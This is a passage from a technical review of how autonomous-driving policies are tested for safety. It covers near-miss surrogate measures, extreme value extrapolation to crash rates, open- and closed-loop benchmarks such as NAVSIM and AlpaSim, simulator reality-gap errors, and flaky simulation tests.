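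Two-dimensional versions of TTC fix some of these failures. They treat each vehicle as a rectangle and calculate when the rectangles would overlap, so they also work for turning and crossing traffic. Salah and colleagues cite a finding that one-dimensional values can be off by roughly 20% even for TTCs below 1.5 seconds. A two-dimensional TTC might have flagged the roundabout crash. It would still miss the tailgater, because it assumes constant motion and two cars that stay at the same speed never overlap.

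### Conflicts and crash records at intersections

A measure that often fails on single encounters can still predict crash rates if its errors average out. The Federal Highway Administration tested this with a program that reads the trajectories from a traffic simulator and lists the conflicts. Its *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)* summarises the 2008 results. Researchers modelled 83 intersections with traffic lights in British Columbia, simulated the morning peak hour at each and compared the conflicts with crashes in insurance records.

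The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.463. Simulated conflicts accounted for 41% of the variation in crash counts between intersections, while models that used only traffic volume accounted for 68%. The comparison slightly favors the traffic models, because they used volumes averaged over the whole day and year. Still, it suggests that some of the correlation between conflicts and crashes may only reflect traffic volume, since busy intersections have more of both. That part of the correlation doesn't help a developer compare two policies on the same simulated roads.

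The study found about 20,000 simulated conflicts for every recorded crash, and the ratio varied by type of conflict. The simulator produced too few conflicts between vehicles on crossing paths, such as left turns in front of oncoming traffic, and this was the only type with no significant correlation with crashes. If a software update reduces rear-end conflicts but increases crossing ones, the change in total conflicts may be a poor predictor of the change in crashes.

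Conflict counts also depend heavily on the simulator. The Federal Highway Administration's full 2008 report, *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation*, gives results for the same intersections simulated in four programs.

| Simulator | Intersection 1, morning | Midday | Evening | Intersection 2, morning | Midday | Evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISSIM | 85 | 84 | 47 | 181 | 215 | 214 |
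| AIMSUN | 271 | 222 | 156 | 997 | 1,107 | 619 |
| TEXAS | 2,178 | 1,359 | 878 | 2,242 | 5,173 | 4,652 |

The fourth program, Paramics, produced 427 conflicts at the first intersection in the morning, so the highest count for that hour was 26 times the lowest. A limit such as "no more than 200 conflicts an hour" would therefore be meaningless unless the simulator was specified. The rankings of the time periods were more consistent across programs. At the first intersection, all four programs produced the most conflicts in the morning and the fewest in the evening, presumably because traffic volumes differed. At the second, VISSIM and TEXAS produced the fewest in the morning, but AIMSUN produced the fewest in the evening.

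The FHWA's researchers also compared 11 pairs of road designs, such as a roundabout and a diamond interchange. Often one design had more conflicts and the other had more severe ones, so which design counted as safer depended on how the analyst weighed number against severity. Several years later, Vasconcelos, Neto and colleagues, in *Validation of the Surrogate Safety Assessment Model for Assessment of Intersection Safety*, still described practical experience with the program as limited and its results as "not consensual".

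### Whether near-crashes and crashes have the same causes

In naturalistic driving studies, researchers record real near-crashes instead of using simulators. They fit cameras and sensors to ordinary people's cars and collect data from everyday driving. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) describes how, because few of the drivers crash, researchers have used near-crashes, hard manoeuvres and unintended lane departures to study distraction, fatigue and teenage drivers. Their conclusions apply to crashes only if the factors that cause near-crashes also cause crashes, and to a similar degree.

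Researchers disagree about how conflicts relate to crashes. According to *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* (2018), some regard them as mutually exclusive events, while others regard a crash as a conflict in which nobody took evasive action. The paper's diagram marks an "unexplained discontinuity" between near-crashes and real crashes. One reason to expect a discontinuity is that every near-crash includes a successful escape. The crash rate is the conflict rate multiplied by the probability that the escape fails, and a count of near-crashes measures only the conflict rate.

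In an invented example, attentive drivers have 1,000 conflicts per million miles and fail to escape one in 1,000, so they crash once. Distracted drivers have 1,500 conflicts over the same distance and fail to escape one in 100, so they crash 15 times. Measured by near-crashes, distraction raises the risk by about half, but it actually multiplies the risk of a crash by 15. Near-crash counts correctly show here that distraction raises risk, but they badly understate the effect of anything that impairs a driver's ability to escape a conflict.

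Both camps may be right, because near-crashes may predict some kinds of crashes and not others. Drivers who misjudge gaps leave margins of varying size, and occasionally they leave none and collide. A driver who falls asleep may crash without having had any near-crashes.

### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

Researchers can use extreme value theory to estimate crashes from near misses without crash records. Hydrologists use the same mathematics to estimate floods higher than any on record. The version now preferred in most traffic studies has four steps.

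The first step is to reverse the sign of each conflict's lowest time-to-collision (TTC), z = −TTC, so a TTC of 1.2 seconds becomes −1.2. Worse conflicts then have higher values, and a crash is any z of 0 or more.

The analyst next chooses a threshold u and keeps only the conflicts above it. For negated TTC, u = −1.5 keeps the conflicts with a TTC under 1.5 seconds. The threshold must be high enough to exclude ordinary driving, which has little to do with crashes, but low enough to leave enough conflicts to analyse.

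Then fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts y = z − u by which the conflicts exceed the threshold:

P(Y > y) = (1 + k·y/s)^(−1/k)

For independent observations, the tail of almost any smooth distribution approaches this form as the threshold rises. The scale s measures how far beyond the threshold a typical conflict goes, and the shape k determines how quickly the tail thins. If k is negative, the tail ends at y = s/|k|.

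Finally, insert the distance from the threshold to a crash, y = 0 − u, and read off the probability that a conflict ends in a crash:

R = (1 + k(0 − u)/s)^(−1/k)

With u = −1.5 and s = 0.4, the results for different shapes are:

| Shape k | Value in the bracket | Crash probability per conflict | Crashes in 10,000 conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.625 | 0.009 | 91 |
| −0.20 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 10 |
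| −0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.000015 | 0.15 |
| −0.30 | below zero | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the fitted tail stops at a TTC of 0.17 seconds, which would make crashes impossible. With these settings, the FHWA's ratio of 20,000 conflicts to one crash corresponds to a shape k of about −0.24. Near that value, raising k by 0.01 roughly triples the crash estimate, and lowering it by 0.01 cuts the estimate to about a fifth.

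Data rarely determine k that precisely. In large samples its standard error is about (1 + k)/√n, where n is the number of conflicts above the threshold. With 400 conflicts and a true shape of −0.20, the standard error is 0.04, so the estimate could plausibly fall anywhere between −0.28 and −0.12. A fit that underestimates k tends to overestimate s, which partly offsets the error. Even with this offset, the estimated crash probability ranges from about 0.00002 to 0.003, a factor of nearly 200. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 6,400 conflicts. A simulator can easily generate that many, but more data from the same simulator do not correct its errors.

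The method's estimate has closely matched the observed crash rate in at least one study. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (Cavadas, Azevedo and colleagues, 2018) used data from 100 volunteers who overtook slower cars on two-lane roads in a driving simulator. In 463 of the 1,287 completed passes, the volunteers were less than 1.5 seconds from the oncoming car when they pulled back in. Another nine attempts ended in a head-on collision. An earlier model, which the paper builds on, used a closely related distribution and only the near misses. Its parameters imply a crash probability of 0.018, if the printed scale of 0.0383 is a misprint for 0.383 (the printed value would make crashes impossible). The observed share was 9 collisions out of 472 near misses and collisions, or 0.019.

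Such close agreement is partly luck. The shape parameter was estimated at −0.236 with a standard error of 0.05, and varying it across its 95% interval while holding the other parameters fixed changes the prediction from 0.002 to 0.04. Still, the result supports the view that conflicts and crashes form a continuum, at least for overtaking, where most of the danger comes from misjudged gaps.

Some papers use "crash risk" for a measure that nobody has compared with crashes. In *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025) applied extreme value theory to trajectories that automated vehicles recorded at 28 sites along Biscayne Boulevard in Miami. They define crash-occurrence risk as the probability that the time to collision (TTC) falls below a set threshold, so their model predicts severe near misses. They report predictive accuracy scores from 0.75 to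 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Predicted and observed crashes in Leeds

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, compared crash estimates from simulated conflicts with real crashes. They simulated five intersections with traffic lights in Leeds, using two kinds of traffic that both matched the real traffic volumes. One followed the Wiedemann model, a set of hand-written rules for how drivers follow each other. The other came from a model trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. The researchers simulated one hour at each intersection five times, computed a two-dimensional TTC for the conflicts and extrapolated to crashes per year.

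The table gives the results for the learned traffic at four of the intersections. "Separate fits" is the average of five predictions, one from each run, and "pooled fit" is a single prediction from the conflicts of all five runs combined. The last column is a scaled-up count of the collisions that occurred in the simulation.

| Intersection | Observed crashes per year | 95% interval | Separate fits | Pooled fit | From simulated crashes |
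|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1.00 | 0.21–2.92 | 1.79 | 0.01 | 0 |
| c | 0.67 | 0.08–2.41 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1,752 |
| d | 2.67 | 1.15–5.25 | 4.25 | 2.11 | 47,304 |
| e | 0.33 | 0.01–1.86 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0 |

The separate fits fell within the interval at all five intersections, and the pooled fits did so at three. The rule-based traffic gave no usable prediction at any of them. Its lowest TTCs formed several separate clusters, which a smooth tail cannot describe, and a second rule-based model had the same problem. Liu and colleagues left both models at their default settings. Earlier studies had obtained predictions from the Wiedemann model, but only after adjusting it to trajectories from the intersections being studied, which is impossible for an unbuilt road because it has no trajectories to use.

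Five hits out of five is weaker evidence than it looks, because the observed rates come from only 17 crashes in three years and their intervals are very wide. Guessing 1.2 crashes per year for every intersection would also have hit all five. Guessing one per year for every intersection would have been off by an average of 0.53 crashes per year, compared with 0.61 for the separate fits and 0.56 for the pooled ones. However, these guesses were chosen with hindsight and can't rank the intersections, while both sets of predictions correctly ranked intersection d first.

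The shape parameter is also unstable. At intersection b, the same simulated conflicts give 1.79 crashes per year with separate fits and 0.01 with a pooled fit. At intersection c, the fitted shape ranged from −0.42 to −0.04 across five runs that differed only by chance. The conversion to a yearly figure adds more uncertainty because it treats every hour of the year like a weekday morning peak. The printed formula also multiplies the crash probability by the number of hours but leaves out the number of conflicts per hour.

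### Policies that brake earlier or fail differently

All the evidence linking conflicts to recorded crashes comes from human drivers, who have similar reaction times and fail in similar ways. A learned policy may differ from them in both respects.

Suppose a car is 18 metres from an obstacle and closing at 12 metres per second, so its time to collision (TTC) is 1.5 seconds. A human who reacts after one second has 6 metres left and crashes, because stopping in that distance requires braking at 12 metres per second squared, above the limit of 8 that Yan and colleagues assume for a car. A policy that reacts after 0.2 seconds has 15.6 metres left and needs to brake at only 4.6 metres per second squared. If such a policy had as many conflicts as human drivers, it would probably have fewer crashes, so a conflict-to-crash ratio taken from human traffic would overestimate its risk.

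Near-miss measures can also underestimate crash risk. A policy might brake early and smoothly for everything it detects, keeping TTC at or above two seconds, but fail to detect one pedestrian in 100,000. In a million encounters, it would have no conflicts by the usual threshold but would hit up to ten people. Extreme value theory cannot estimate this risk from near misses because it requires outcomes to vary smoothly from near misses to crashes, and these crashes come from a separate process that does not appear in the near-miss data.

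The Leeds results appear to contain a real example. The learned traffic model is a driving policy that steers every car in the simulation. At intersection d, its conflicts led to a forecast of 4.25 crashes per year, but its cars collided 27 times in five simulated hours, which the table converts to 47,304 per year. Even if the printed formula leaves out 1,000 conflicts an hour, correcting it would raise the forecast to only 4,250. Liu and colleagues attribute the unrealistic collisions to a lack of crashes in the training data. The data did include many conflicts that human drivers got out of, so the model's conflicts resembled human ones and came close to predicting the human crash rate, but they did not predict how often the model itself would crash.

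The mismatch is worrying for anyone who relies on near misses to judge a policy trained on human driving. A policy intended for the road would not collide five times an hour, though, and the car's other software should catch some of its errors. The mismatch also affects simulations in which such a model drives the surrounding traffic, because that traffic will cause some of the collisions. Sampling methods that steer a simulator towards rare crashes avoid extrapolating from near misses, but they depend on the simulated crashes being realistic.

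*PRISMA* offers a way to derive a measure that takes account of the driver. It uses recorded traffic and a model of a particular automated driving system to estimate the risk when that system is driving. Such a measure would account for the difference in reaction time, but it would account for the undetected pedestrian only if the model included the system's detection failures. A developer who could model those failures accurately would already know most of what the measure is supposed to reveal.

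A company with a large fleet could instead measure how near misses relate to crashes for its own policy. At Waymo's early rate of minor contacts, about 13 million miles would be enough, and the company could count near misses in the logs from the same miles. It could then check whether the routes and software versions with more near misses also had more contacts. It would have to repeat the check after any update that changed how the policy perceives other road users, because such an update could change the number of crashes without changing the number of near misses.

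## Testing on recorded drives and in interactive simulation

A developer can look for collisions and near misses without letting the policy drive. An open-loop test only compares the policy's outputs with a recorded human drive. It is fast and gives the same result every time. A closed-loop test in CARLA, in which the policy drives in simulation, takes hours per model, and its results vary between runs. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put this variation at about 5 points out of 100 for the same model in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*

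### Scoring a policy on a recording

The program picks one moment in the recording and gives the policy the camera images and speed up to that point. The policy returns the positions it plans to occupy over the next few seconds. The program measures how far each planned position lies from where the human driver actually was, and averages the distances:

ADE = (1/H) × Σ_h ‖p̂_h − p_h‖

Here p̂_h is the planned position at step h, p_h is the recorded one and H is the number of steps. This is the average displacement error; the final displacement error uses only the last step. The program then moves to the next recorded moment, regardless of the planned path, and finally averages the errors over all moments.

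A plan that passes a cyclist one metre too close has the same displacement error as one that leaves an extra metre. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so a policy that fails only in emergencies can have a very low average error. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a small network given only the car's own speed and acceleration, and no images, matched the best displacement scores on a widely used dataset. In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let a similar network without images drive in simulation, and it completed 13% of its routes on average.

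### How small errors compound

Suppose every plan puts the car 2 centimetres too far to the right half a second later. In the open-loop test, the next plan starts from the human driver's position again, so the error is always 2 centimetres. Once the policy drives, each plan starts where the last one left the car. If x_n is the sideways offset in metres after n steps, then

x_(n+1) = (1 + g) × x_n + 0.02

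where g describes how the policy responds to being off-centre. With g = −0.1 it removes a tenth of the offset at each step, and with g = 0 it ignores the offset. With g = 0.1 it adds a tenth, which could happen if the training recordings contained no off-centre driving and the policy misreads the unfamiliar view.

| Response to an offset | Open-loop error (m) | Offset after 5 s (m) | After 10 s (m) | After 20 s (m) |
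|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers back, g = −0.1 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Ignores it, g = 0 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Steers further out, g = 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 1.15 | 8.85 |

The open-loop scores are identical because g matters only when the car is off-centre, and the car is never off-centre in the recording. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. The first policy stays in its lane indefinitely, the second reaches the line after 20 seconds, and the third crosses it in less than 9.

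A short closed-loop test can also miss the problem. After 5 seconds, the three cars are within 20 centimetres of one another. Each policy drives for the same 5 seconds in one of the two tracks of NVIDIA's AlpaSim contest (Shu, Hong and Guo, 2026, *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer*).

Lin and colleagues saw errors compound in UniAD, a network that turns camera images into a planned path. They rebuilt recorded scenes in a simulator and repeated the open-loop test with the simulated images. UniAD's error hardly changed. When UniAD drove, its error became much larger, especially for the part of the path several seconds ahead, so the simulated images were not the main cause.

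### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, still uses recordings but replaces the displacement error with safety checks. The policy makes one plan, a simulated car follows it for 4 seconds, and everyone else moves as they did in the recording. The score is

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

According to *iPad* (2025), which uses the score in training, NC drops to 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, and to 0.5 if it hits a static object. DAC is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area, TTC is 0 if the time to collision falls below one second, and C is 0 if the ride is too rough. EP measures progress relative to a rule-based planner. A safe, smooth plan with 80% of the planner's progress scores 0.92, but the same plan scores 0.50 if its time to collision falls to 0.9 seconds. Wang and colleagues class NAVSIM as open-loop because the policy never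 observes the results of its plan.

They looked for published models with scores on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in CARLA. Bench2Drive's driving score works like version 2.0 of CARLA's leaderboard score. Of 15 models, eight had complete results. (All scores are out of 100.)

| Model | NAVSIM score | NAVSIM collision part (NC) | Bench2Drive driving score |
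|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 83.0 |

The Spearman correlation between the NAVSIM score and the driving score is 0.90 (p = 0.002). A useful error measure should have a correlation near −1 with the driving score, but for displacement error Wang and colleagues report only −0.36 (p = 0.43) across seven models scored under a stricter version of the closed-loop rules. Recalculating from their published numbers gives about −0.14, which is also not significant. UniAD had the smallest displacement error of the seven and the second-worst driving score.

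These correlations are imprecise because they come from only seven or eight models. An approximate 95% interval for the NAVSIM correlation runs from 0.5 to 0.98. For displacement error, the interval around −0.36 runs from about −0.9 to 0.5, so these data alone cannot rule out that displacement error is a good predictor. The NAVSIM correlation of 0.90 also depends heavily on the three weakest models, which both benchmarks rank last, in the same order. Among the other five, the correlation is only 0.6. The eight models differ in sensors, network size and training data, and most of the driving scores come from a single run.

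The collision part of the score matters more for safety than the total, but its correlation with the driving score is only 0.45, compared with 0.83 for progress. This is partly because seven of the eight models have collision scores within 0.8 points of each other. Progress also has an advantage as a predictor because the driving score rewards finishing the route. The study doesn't show whether models with fewer open-loop collisions also have fewer closed-loop ones.

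SafeDrive has the best collision score, yet it falls from third place on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful because, by their description, the rules behind these eight driving scores move slow driving into a separate measure. SafeDrive's lower driving score doesn't mean that it crashed more.

### Weighting errors by uncertainty

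*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) compared many more models, but all 82 were versions of one driving network, TransFuser. The versions differed in the image-processing part, the length of training and whether the network received laser-scanner data. Some also had a random 10% to 30% of the network switched off. The models drove 36 routes in CARLA, with an average length of 1.5 kilometres.

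Two older open-loop metrics looked promising in simpler tests but had Pearson correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score. The first sorts each action into one of three classes, such as left, straight and right, and counts how often its class differs from the expert driver's. The second counts errors larger than a tenth of the expert's action.

Aich and colleagues suspected that failures happen mostly where a model is unsure. To measure this, they run the network several times on the same input, switching off different random parts each time, and take the variance u_i of its outputs. The new metric multiplies each error by this variance:

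UWE = Σ_t β_t × average over i of (u_i^γ × L_t,i)

L_t,i is the error on input i under metric t, γ sets how strongly uncertainty counts, and the β_t are tuned weights. With γ = 1, an error of 0.1 counts as 0.001 where the variance is 0.01, and as 0.02 where it is 0.2. The same mistake therefore adds far more at a confusing junction than on an empty road.

The correlation rose to 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier metric, and reached 0.80 when separately trained networks supplied the uncertainty estimate. At 0.69, the metric accounts for about half the variation in driving scores. That may be an overestimate, because the deliberately weakened models widen the range of scores. NAVSIM's score correlated less well than the new metric in this test, which is a reason not to expect 0.90 in other settings. A confidently wrong model would also not receive the extra weight.

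Unlike Wang and colleagues, Aich and colleagues tested their metric on physical vehicles, though small ones. On a level floor under constant light, a robot had to handle traffic lights and mechanical toys crossing its path, and the uncertainty-weighted error had the highest correlation with every measure of performance. A radio-controlled car then drove a longer route across an uneven pedestrian plaza, with five turns and three people crossing. There the uncertainty-weighted error best predicted whether the car finished its route, but the plain error in steering and throttle better predicted the driving score. The networks were simpler, however, and tests on these vehicles reveal little about crashes in traffic.

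### Replayed traffic, reactive traffic and re-rendered scenes

In many closed-loop tests, the policy controls its own car while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built such a test from 800 traffic scenes filmed by roadside cameras at 15 intersections in Beijing. They chose replay because existing models of reactive road users can behave erratically at busy intersections, and because there is no reliable way to check that the reactions are realistic.

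But replayed road users can't respond to what the policy does. If the policy brakes for a pedestrian whom the human driver had passed, a van behind will keep to its recorded speed and hit the car. Replay can also make a policy look safer than it is. Wang and colleagues point out that when the policy's car cuts in narrowly, the recorded driver carries on, whereas a real one might brake or swerve into someone else.

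Reactive traffic removes this problem, but the test then depends on a model of how people drive, which can cause unrealistic collisions, as in the Leeds study. NAVSIM's second version adds reactive background traffic. It also tests policies in situations that the human driver never reached, according to OpenDriveLab, which runs a contest based on this version.

Simulators also differ in how they produce images. CARLA draws an artificial world, while AlpaSim normally reconstructs each scene from a real car's camera recordings and renders it from wherever the policy has taken the car. The reconstructed images are good near the recorded path, but farther from it they show blur, ghost images and missing objects. Rendering errors can change test results. *RECAST* (2026) found that the same policy got different closed-loop scores when only the method of drawing other vehicles changed.

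### AlpaSim's four-metre rule

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes AlpaSim tests in which a collision or an exit from the road counts only while the car is within 4 metres of the recorded path. The likely reason is that image quality drops farther from the path, so a crash there may result more from the rendering than from the policy.

The rule also leaves out the worst results of compounding errors. The third policy in the drift example would be more than 4 metres off course after 16 seconds, and nothing it hit from then on would count. NVIDIA's contest avoids this problem by giving a zero score for straying that far, but this also penalises sensible detours.

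Another exclusion affects more collisions. AlpaSim counts front and side impacts as at-fault collisions, but not rear impacts (*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, 2026). A policy is therefore not penalized when a replayed car runs into it from behind, but the metric also misses the danger of braking for no reason, which can cause rear-end crashes on real roads.

Excluding rear collisions can change a comparison between policies substantially. NVIDIA tested two policies on 574 scenes. One collided in 6.9% of them and the other in 4.2%, which is 39% lower. Without rear collisions, the rates are 1.6% and 1.3%, which is 19% lower and a difference of about two scenes.

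Shu and colleagues found that making a driving network safer can lower its score. They added simple safeguards, such as keeping a stopped car still until the vehicle ahead moved away. The number of scenes with an at-fault collision or an exit from the road fell from 103 to 90 out of 3,625, but the average score dropped from 0.936 to 0.924 because the car fell behind the human driver.

### When two simulators agree

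NVIDIA also ran four policies in two simulators. The usual one rebuilds scenes from recordings, while OmniDreams generates the images with a video model. The policies ranked in the same order by total incidents in both. NVIDIA calls this "direct evidence" that OmniDreams is a faithful proxy for the real world, reasoning that the rebuilt scenes closely match the recordings near the recorded path.

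The two simulators ranked the policies in the same order, so the choice between these two image sources did not change the ranking. The experiment included no road driving, so this agreement is not yet evidence about driving on real roads. The simulators shared traffic, vehicle physics and scoring rules, and an error in any of these could distort both rankings in the same way. Three of the four policies were also the same model with four, two and one cameras, and any reasonable simulator should rank those three correctly.

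The NAVSIM result has the same limit, because Bench2Drive is itself a simulation. Correlations do not simply carry over from one link to the next. If an open-loop score has a Pearson correlation of r₁ with a closed-loop score, and the closed-loop score has a correlation of r₂ with road safety, then the correlation between the open-loop score and road safety can lie anywhere in the range

r₁r₂ ± √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)]

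With r₁ = 0.9 and an invented r₂ of 0.5, the range is 0.07 to 0.83. The open-loop score could be almost useless or quite good, and developers could not find out which by running more simulations. To measure r₂, they need physical results for the same policies. They can then use open-loop results, which take little compute, to sharpen the estimates from a small number of physical tests.

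## How simulator errors change safety results

The reality gap is the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real one. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, describe two ways the gap can make a test misleading. If the simulator is easier than the road, the policy passes tests it would fail in reality, which gives developers false confidence. A simulator that is harder than the road produces false alarms, and engineers spend time on failures that would not happen in reality.

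### Four errors at one crossing

Take again the pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. The car travels at v = 14 metres per second (31 miles per hour), detects the pedestrian D metres ahead, starts to brake after t seconds and then brakes at a constant rate a. When it stops, the distance left is

gap = D − v·t − v²/(2a)

Suppose that in the simulator D is 25 metres, t is 0.5 seconds and a is 7 metres per second squared. The car covers 7 metres before the brakes act and another 14 while braking, so it stops 4 metres short. A second car follows 10 metres behind at the same speed. Its simulated driver reacts after half a second, brakes equally hard and stops 3 metres behind the first car. The collision cost is 0, and so is the stricter cost that penalises any gap below one metre.

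Each row of the table changes one of the simulator's values to what it might be on the road.

| Model | In the simulator | On the road | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Policy detects the pedestrian at 25 m | 18 m, in low sun | Car hits the pedestrian at 6.5 m/s |
| Other road users | Following driver reacts after 0.5 s | 1 s | Following car hits the test car at 7 m/s |
| Vehicle dynamics | Car brakes at 7 m/s² | 5 m/s², on a wet road | Car hits the pedestrian at 4 m/s |
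| Timing | Brakes act after 0.5 s | 0.8 s | Car hits the pedestrian at 1.7 m/s |

In every row, the simulated cost is 0 and the real cost is 1, so the simulator gives false confidence. If the two middle columns were swapped, the same errors would produce four false alarms.

An error changes whether the simulator records a collision only if it is larger than the policy's margin. At 14 metres per second, a delay of 0.3 seconds uses up 4.2 metres, which causes a collision if the car has 4 metres to spare but not if it has 5. So a simulator can be accurate enough for routine driving and still give wrong results in the close encounters that determine the safety score.

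Errors can also cancel each other out, so correcting only one can make the simulator's results less accurate. Suppose the simulator still overstates the car's grip on a wet road, but its murky images delay detection, so that the policy detects the pedestrian at 25 metres instead of the 30.6 it would manage on the road. The simulated and real cars then both stop 4 metres short of the pedestrian. If engineers correct the images but not the grip, the simulated gap grows to 9.6 metres while the real gap stays at 4.

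Sensor errors are particularly hard to judge by eye, because a driving network can respond differently to two images that look alike to people. In *FlowSim*, Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues (2026) therefore give the same network real and simulated data for the same moment and measure how far apart its planned paths are. This test is more relevant than image quality, but it needs a real recording of each moment, so it can't check the views that arise once the policy leaves the recorded path. Their own simulator predicts the network's internal representation of the scene without generating images, in about 0.05 seconds per step.

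### How often researchers check safety outcomes

Lambertenghi and colleagues searched 4,195 publications and found 235 studies that measure the reality gap in driving tests or try to reduce it. They recorded what each study measured. A study can appear in several rows.

| What the study reported | Studies out of 235 |
|---|---|
| Sensor or perception comparison | 107 |
| Driving behaviour or trajectories | 96 |
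| Vehicle dynamics | 37 |
| Any safety or event outcome | 34 |
| Collision or crash rate (included in the 34) | 26 |
| At least two of the four families of metrics | 61 |
| All four families | 3 |
| No substantive evaluation | 16 |

Only one study in seven reports any safety outcome. Collision rates appear in 26 studies, so at most 26 compared simulated collisions with real ones. The true number may be lower, because a study counts even if all its collisions were simulated. Tracing an error from the sensors through the car's behaviour to a crash requires several families of measurements, which 61 studies have. But a study can report both image quality and braking without testing whether one affects the other, and the mapping doesn't establish how many studies tested this.

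The literature therefore contains much evidence on whether simulated images and trajectories resemble real ones, but little on whether simulated crash counts do. 84 studies focus only on perception, while 21 focus only on the car's steering, braking and motion. Of the 179 studies that try to reduce the gap, only two model computing hardware delays, although the crossing example shows that a few tenths of a second can decide a test.

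The mapping covers only peer-reviewed work in English since 2018 from one database, Scopus, and leaves out industrial reports. Companies that operate fleets can compare simulation with reality far more often than universities can, and their unpublished evidence may be better than the published record suggests. The three reviewers also divided most of the screening, and they checked how well their classifications agreed on only ten studies. A few misclassified papers could explain small differences between the counts, but not the gap between 107 and 34.

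### When two simulators disagree

Running the same tests in a second simulator is an easy check that needs no road data. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) did this for two open-source driving systems that also run on research vehicles, testing each in a detailed simulator and a simple one. For the first system, Autoware Mini, the detailed simulator was CARLA, with simulated laser scans and rigid-body physics. The simple one gave the system the exact position of every obstacle and used a basic model of the car's motion.

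Across 592 scenarios in total, the two simulators produced the same pass-or-fail result in 78.5% of cases for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for the second system, FrenetiX. Most of these matching results were passes. Only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both simulators, which is fewer than one in ten of those that failed in at least one. This overlap in failures is the relevant figure for finding where a policy is dangerous.

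Some of these failures did not involve a collision. In the pedestrian test, coming within a metre of the pedestrian while moving counted as a failure, and FrenetiX could also fail by ending up more than 2 metres from its goal. Near such thresholds, a small difference between the simulators can change whether a run passes or fails.

The choice of simulator also affected what a search for dangerous scenarios could find. Sorokin and colleagues used a program to search for failures when another car cuts in, and counted only those that CARLA confirmed. In the simple simulator, the program ran about 610 tests per attempt and found no confirmed failures. In CARLA, it ran 320 and found 129. They then trained a classifier to predict where the two simulators would agree, and used the simple one only there. This method found about twice as many confirmed failures as running every test in CARLA. But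 when they took a sample of the tests that had passed in the simple simulator and reran them in CARLA, 20% of the pedestrian tests failed.

Similar disagreements arise between simulators that all produce camera images. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tested three lane-keeping networks in the simulators BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. On one 70-metre road with three bends, the same network stayed in its lane in Udacity and left it in the other two. When a search for failures used only one simulator, an average of 47% of the failures it found also occurred in both of the others.

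Their remedy is to search in two simulators at once and confirm the results in the third, which raised the share to 70%. Some of that rise comes from the method itself, since a failure is counted only after two of the three simulators have produced it. The benefit also varied widely. Pairing BeamNG with Donkey gave a share of 99% for one network and 25% for another.

The paper treats a failure that occurs in all three simulators as a true defect of the network. This is a reasonable way to decide which failures to investigate first, but it is weaker evidence of how the network would behave on a real road, because three simulators with clean asphalt and sunny weather can share an error. A failure in only one simulator may also be real, since that simulator may be the one that models the relevant physics correctly.

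### When one simulator gives different results

A test is flaky if the same software sometimes passes it and sometimes fails. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant differences between CARLA runs that started from identical conditions. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) summarizes another CARLA study, *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025), in which a third of the driving scenarios were potentially flaky. The summary lists software bugs and the rendering engine among the causes. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that only 1% to 5% of tests were flaky in a different set-up, and the researchers removed those tests from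 their data.

Removing scenarios whose results vary between runs is convenient for training a classifier but risky for a safety assessment, because close encounters are the most likely to vary. Suppose a policy hits a pedestrian in one run out of five on average. A single run has an 80% chance of showing no collision, and five independent runs have a 33% chance. Discarding the scenario would remove these collisions from the assessment.

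The opposite rule, counting only failures that occur every time, has a similar effect. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco ran each failure five times in each simulator they used for confirmation and counted it only if the car failed every time. A road on which the car had an 80% chance of leaving its lane on each run, in both of the other simulators, would meet that standard only 11% of the time. The 47% figure may therefore understate how many failures carried over, though probably not by much, because on a set of easier roads the car's distance from the lane centre varied by less than 0.7 metres over ten repeats, and the car had to be 2.2 metres from the centre to fail.

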